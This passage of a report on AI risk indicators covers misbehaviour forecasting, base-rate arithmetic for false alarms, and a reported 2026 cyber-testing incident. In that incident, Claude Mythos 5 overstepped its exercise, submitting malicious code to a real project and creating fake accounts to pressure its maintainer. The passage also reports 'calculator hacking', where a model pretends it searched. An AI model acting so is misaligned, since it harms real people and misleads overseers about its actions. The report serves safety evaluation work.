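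The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes that were at least 1.5-fold, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, the simulation also beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed this much. But Williams and colleagues could identify those 11 only after release, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on cases selected because they changed.

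The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the observed rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the environment where they generated the test answers and the one ChatGPT users see. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate the answers, which they have since corrected. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment, an estimate they can test on the next release.

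The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the observed rates, but they had updated their method when the model was already in use, so the test falls between a backtest and a live test. They also used the same grader before and after release, so the comparison checks how well they predicted the grader's verdicts. Misbehaviour that the grader misses both times would not appear as an error.

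Outsiders can't use private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public ones from 2023 and 2024. The correlation fell to 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use, which now matters most for safety but was rare in the older conversations.

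Neither version can provide much evidence about catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

### A correct judgement and a harmful act

Another possible risk indicator is whether a model can recognise that an act would harm people. An incident in July 2026 shows that a model can recognise this and still commit the act.

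The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

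Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked separately, it said an attack would harm real people. During the exercise, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A test of whether the model could recognise harm would have given a reassuring result and failed to predict what it did.

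These results come from variations of one scenario. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of such actions, based on 43 runs, is about 10% to 36%, and it applies only to that exercise under those conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so a peculiarity of Mythos 5 is a less likely explanation. One clear counterexample is enough to show that a correct answer does not guarantee safe conduct, but it does not show how often judgement and conduct diverge in other kinds of work. Estimating how well such answers predict conduct would require many different scenarios.

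### False alarms when danger is rare

Even an accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that an indicator flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless models that it clears. Suppose both are 90% and 2% of models are dangerous. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the indicator flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 15%, are right:

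Share of alarms that are right = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

Specificity would have to rise to about 98% for half the alarms to be correct. The result also depends heavily on the base rate. Two per cent might be reasonable for all models released in a year but far too low for the few most capable ones. If a quarter of the models in a group were dangerous, 75% of the same indicator's alarms would be correct.

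If a second indicator is equally accurate and its errors are independent, 62% of the models that both flag will be dangerous. This supports screening models with a cheap benchmark, then checking the ones it flags in a human trial. A second benchmark with similar questions would help much less, because it would tend to be wrong about the same models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that giving outside evaluators more access and time would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

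Someone who favours precaution can accept that 85% of alarms are false. If an alarm delays a company by a few weeks and a miss could kill thousands of people, several false alarms are acceptable for each correct one. The acceptable number depends on the *benefit ratio*, which is the loss that a precaution prevents when a model is dangerous divided by the loss it causes. With the indicator above, acting on an alarm is worthwhile if that ratio exceeds 116/18, or 6.4.

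But two of the 884 models that the indicator clears are dangerous, so if the benefit ratio exceeds 442, the precaution is worthwhile for all the cleared models too, and the indicator no longer affects the decision. The table gives both limits for other error rates, still assuming that 2% of models are dangerous.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Act on an alarm if the benefit ratio exceeds | Act even without an alarm if it exceeds |
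|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 6.4 | 442 |
| 50% | 90% | 10.8 | 89 |
| 90% | 50% | 28 | 246 |
| 50% | 50% (no better than chance) | 50 | 50 |

The precautionary argument therefore works best for precautions that impose little burden, and it does not need a very accurate indicator. Sensitivity matters more than specificity when missing a dangerous model would do great harm. If the benefit ratio is 100, for example, an indicator with 90% sensitivity and only 50% specificity is good enough to decide which models need the precaution. An indicator with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity is not, because it misses so many dangerous models that the models it clears need the precaution too.

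Sensitivity is also harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an indicator detects at least 90% of dangerous models, evaluators would need to test it on 29 independent dangerous models and have it detect every one. None of the trials described above established that a model could enable a novice to build a working weapon, so evaluators do not yet have a single confirmed dangerous model to test an indicator on.
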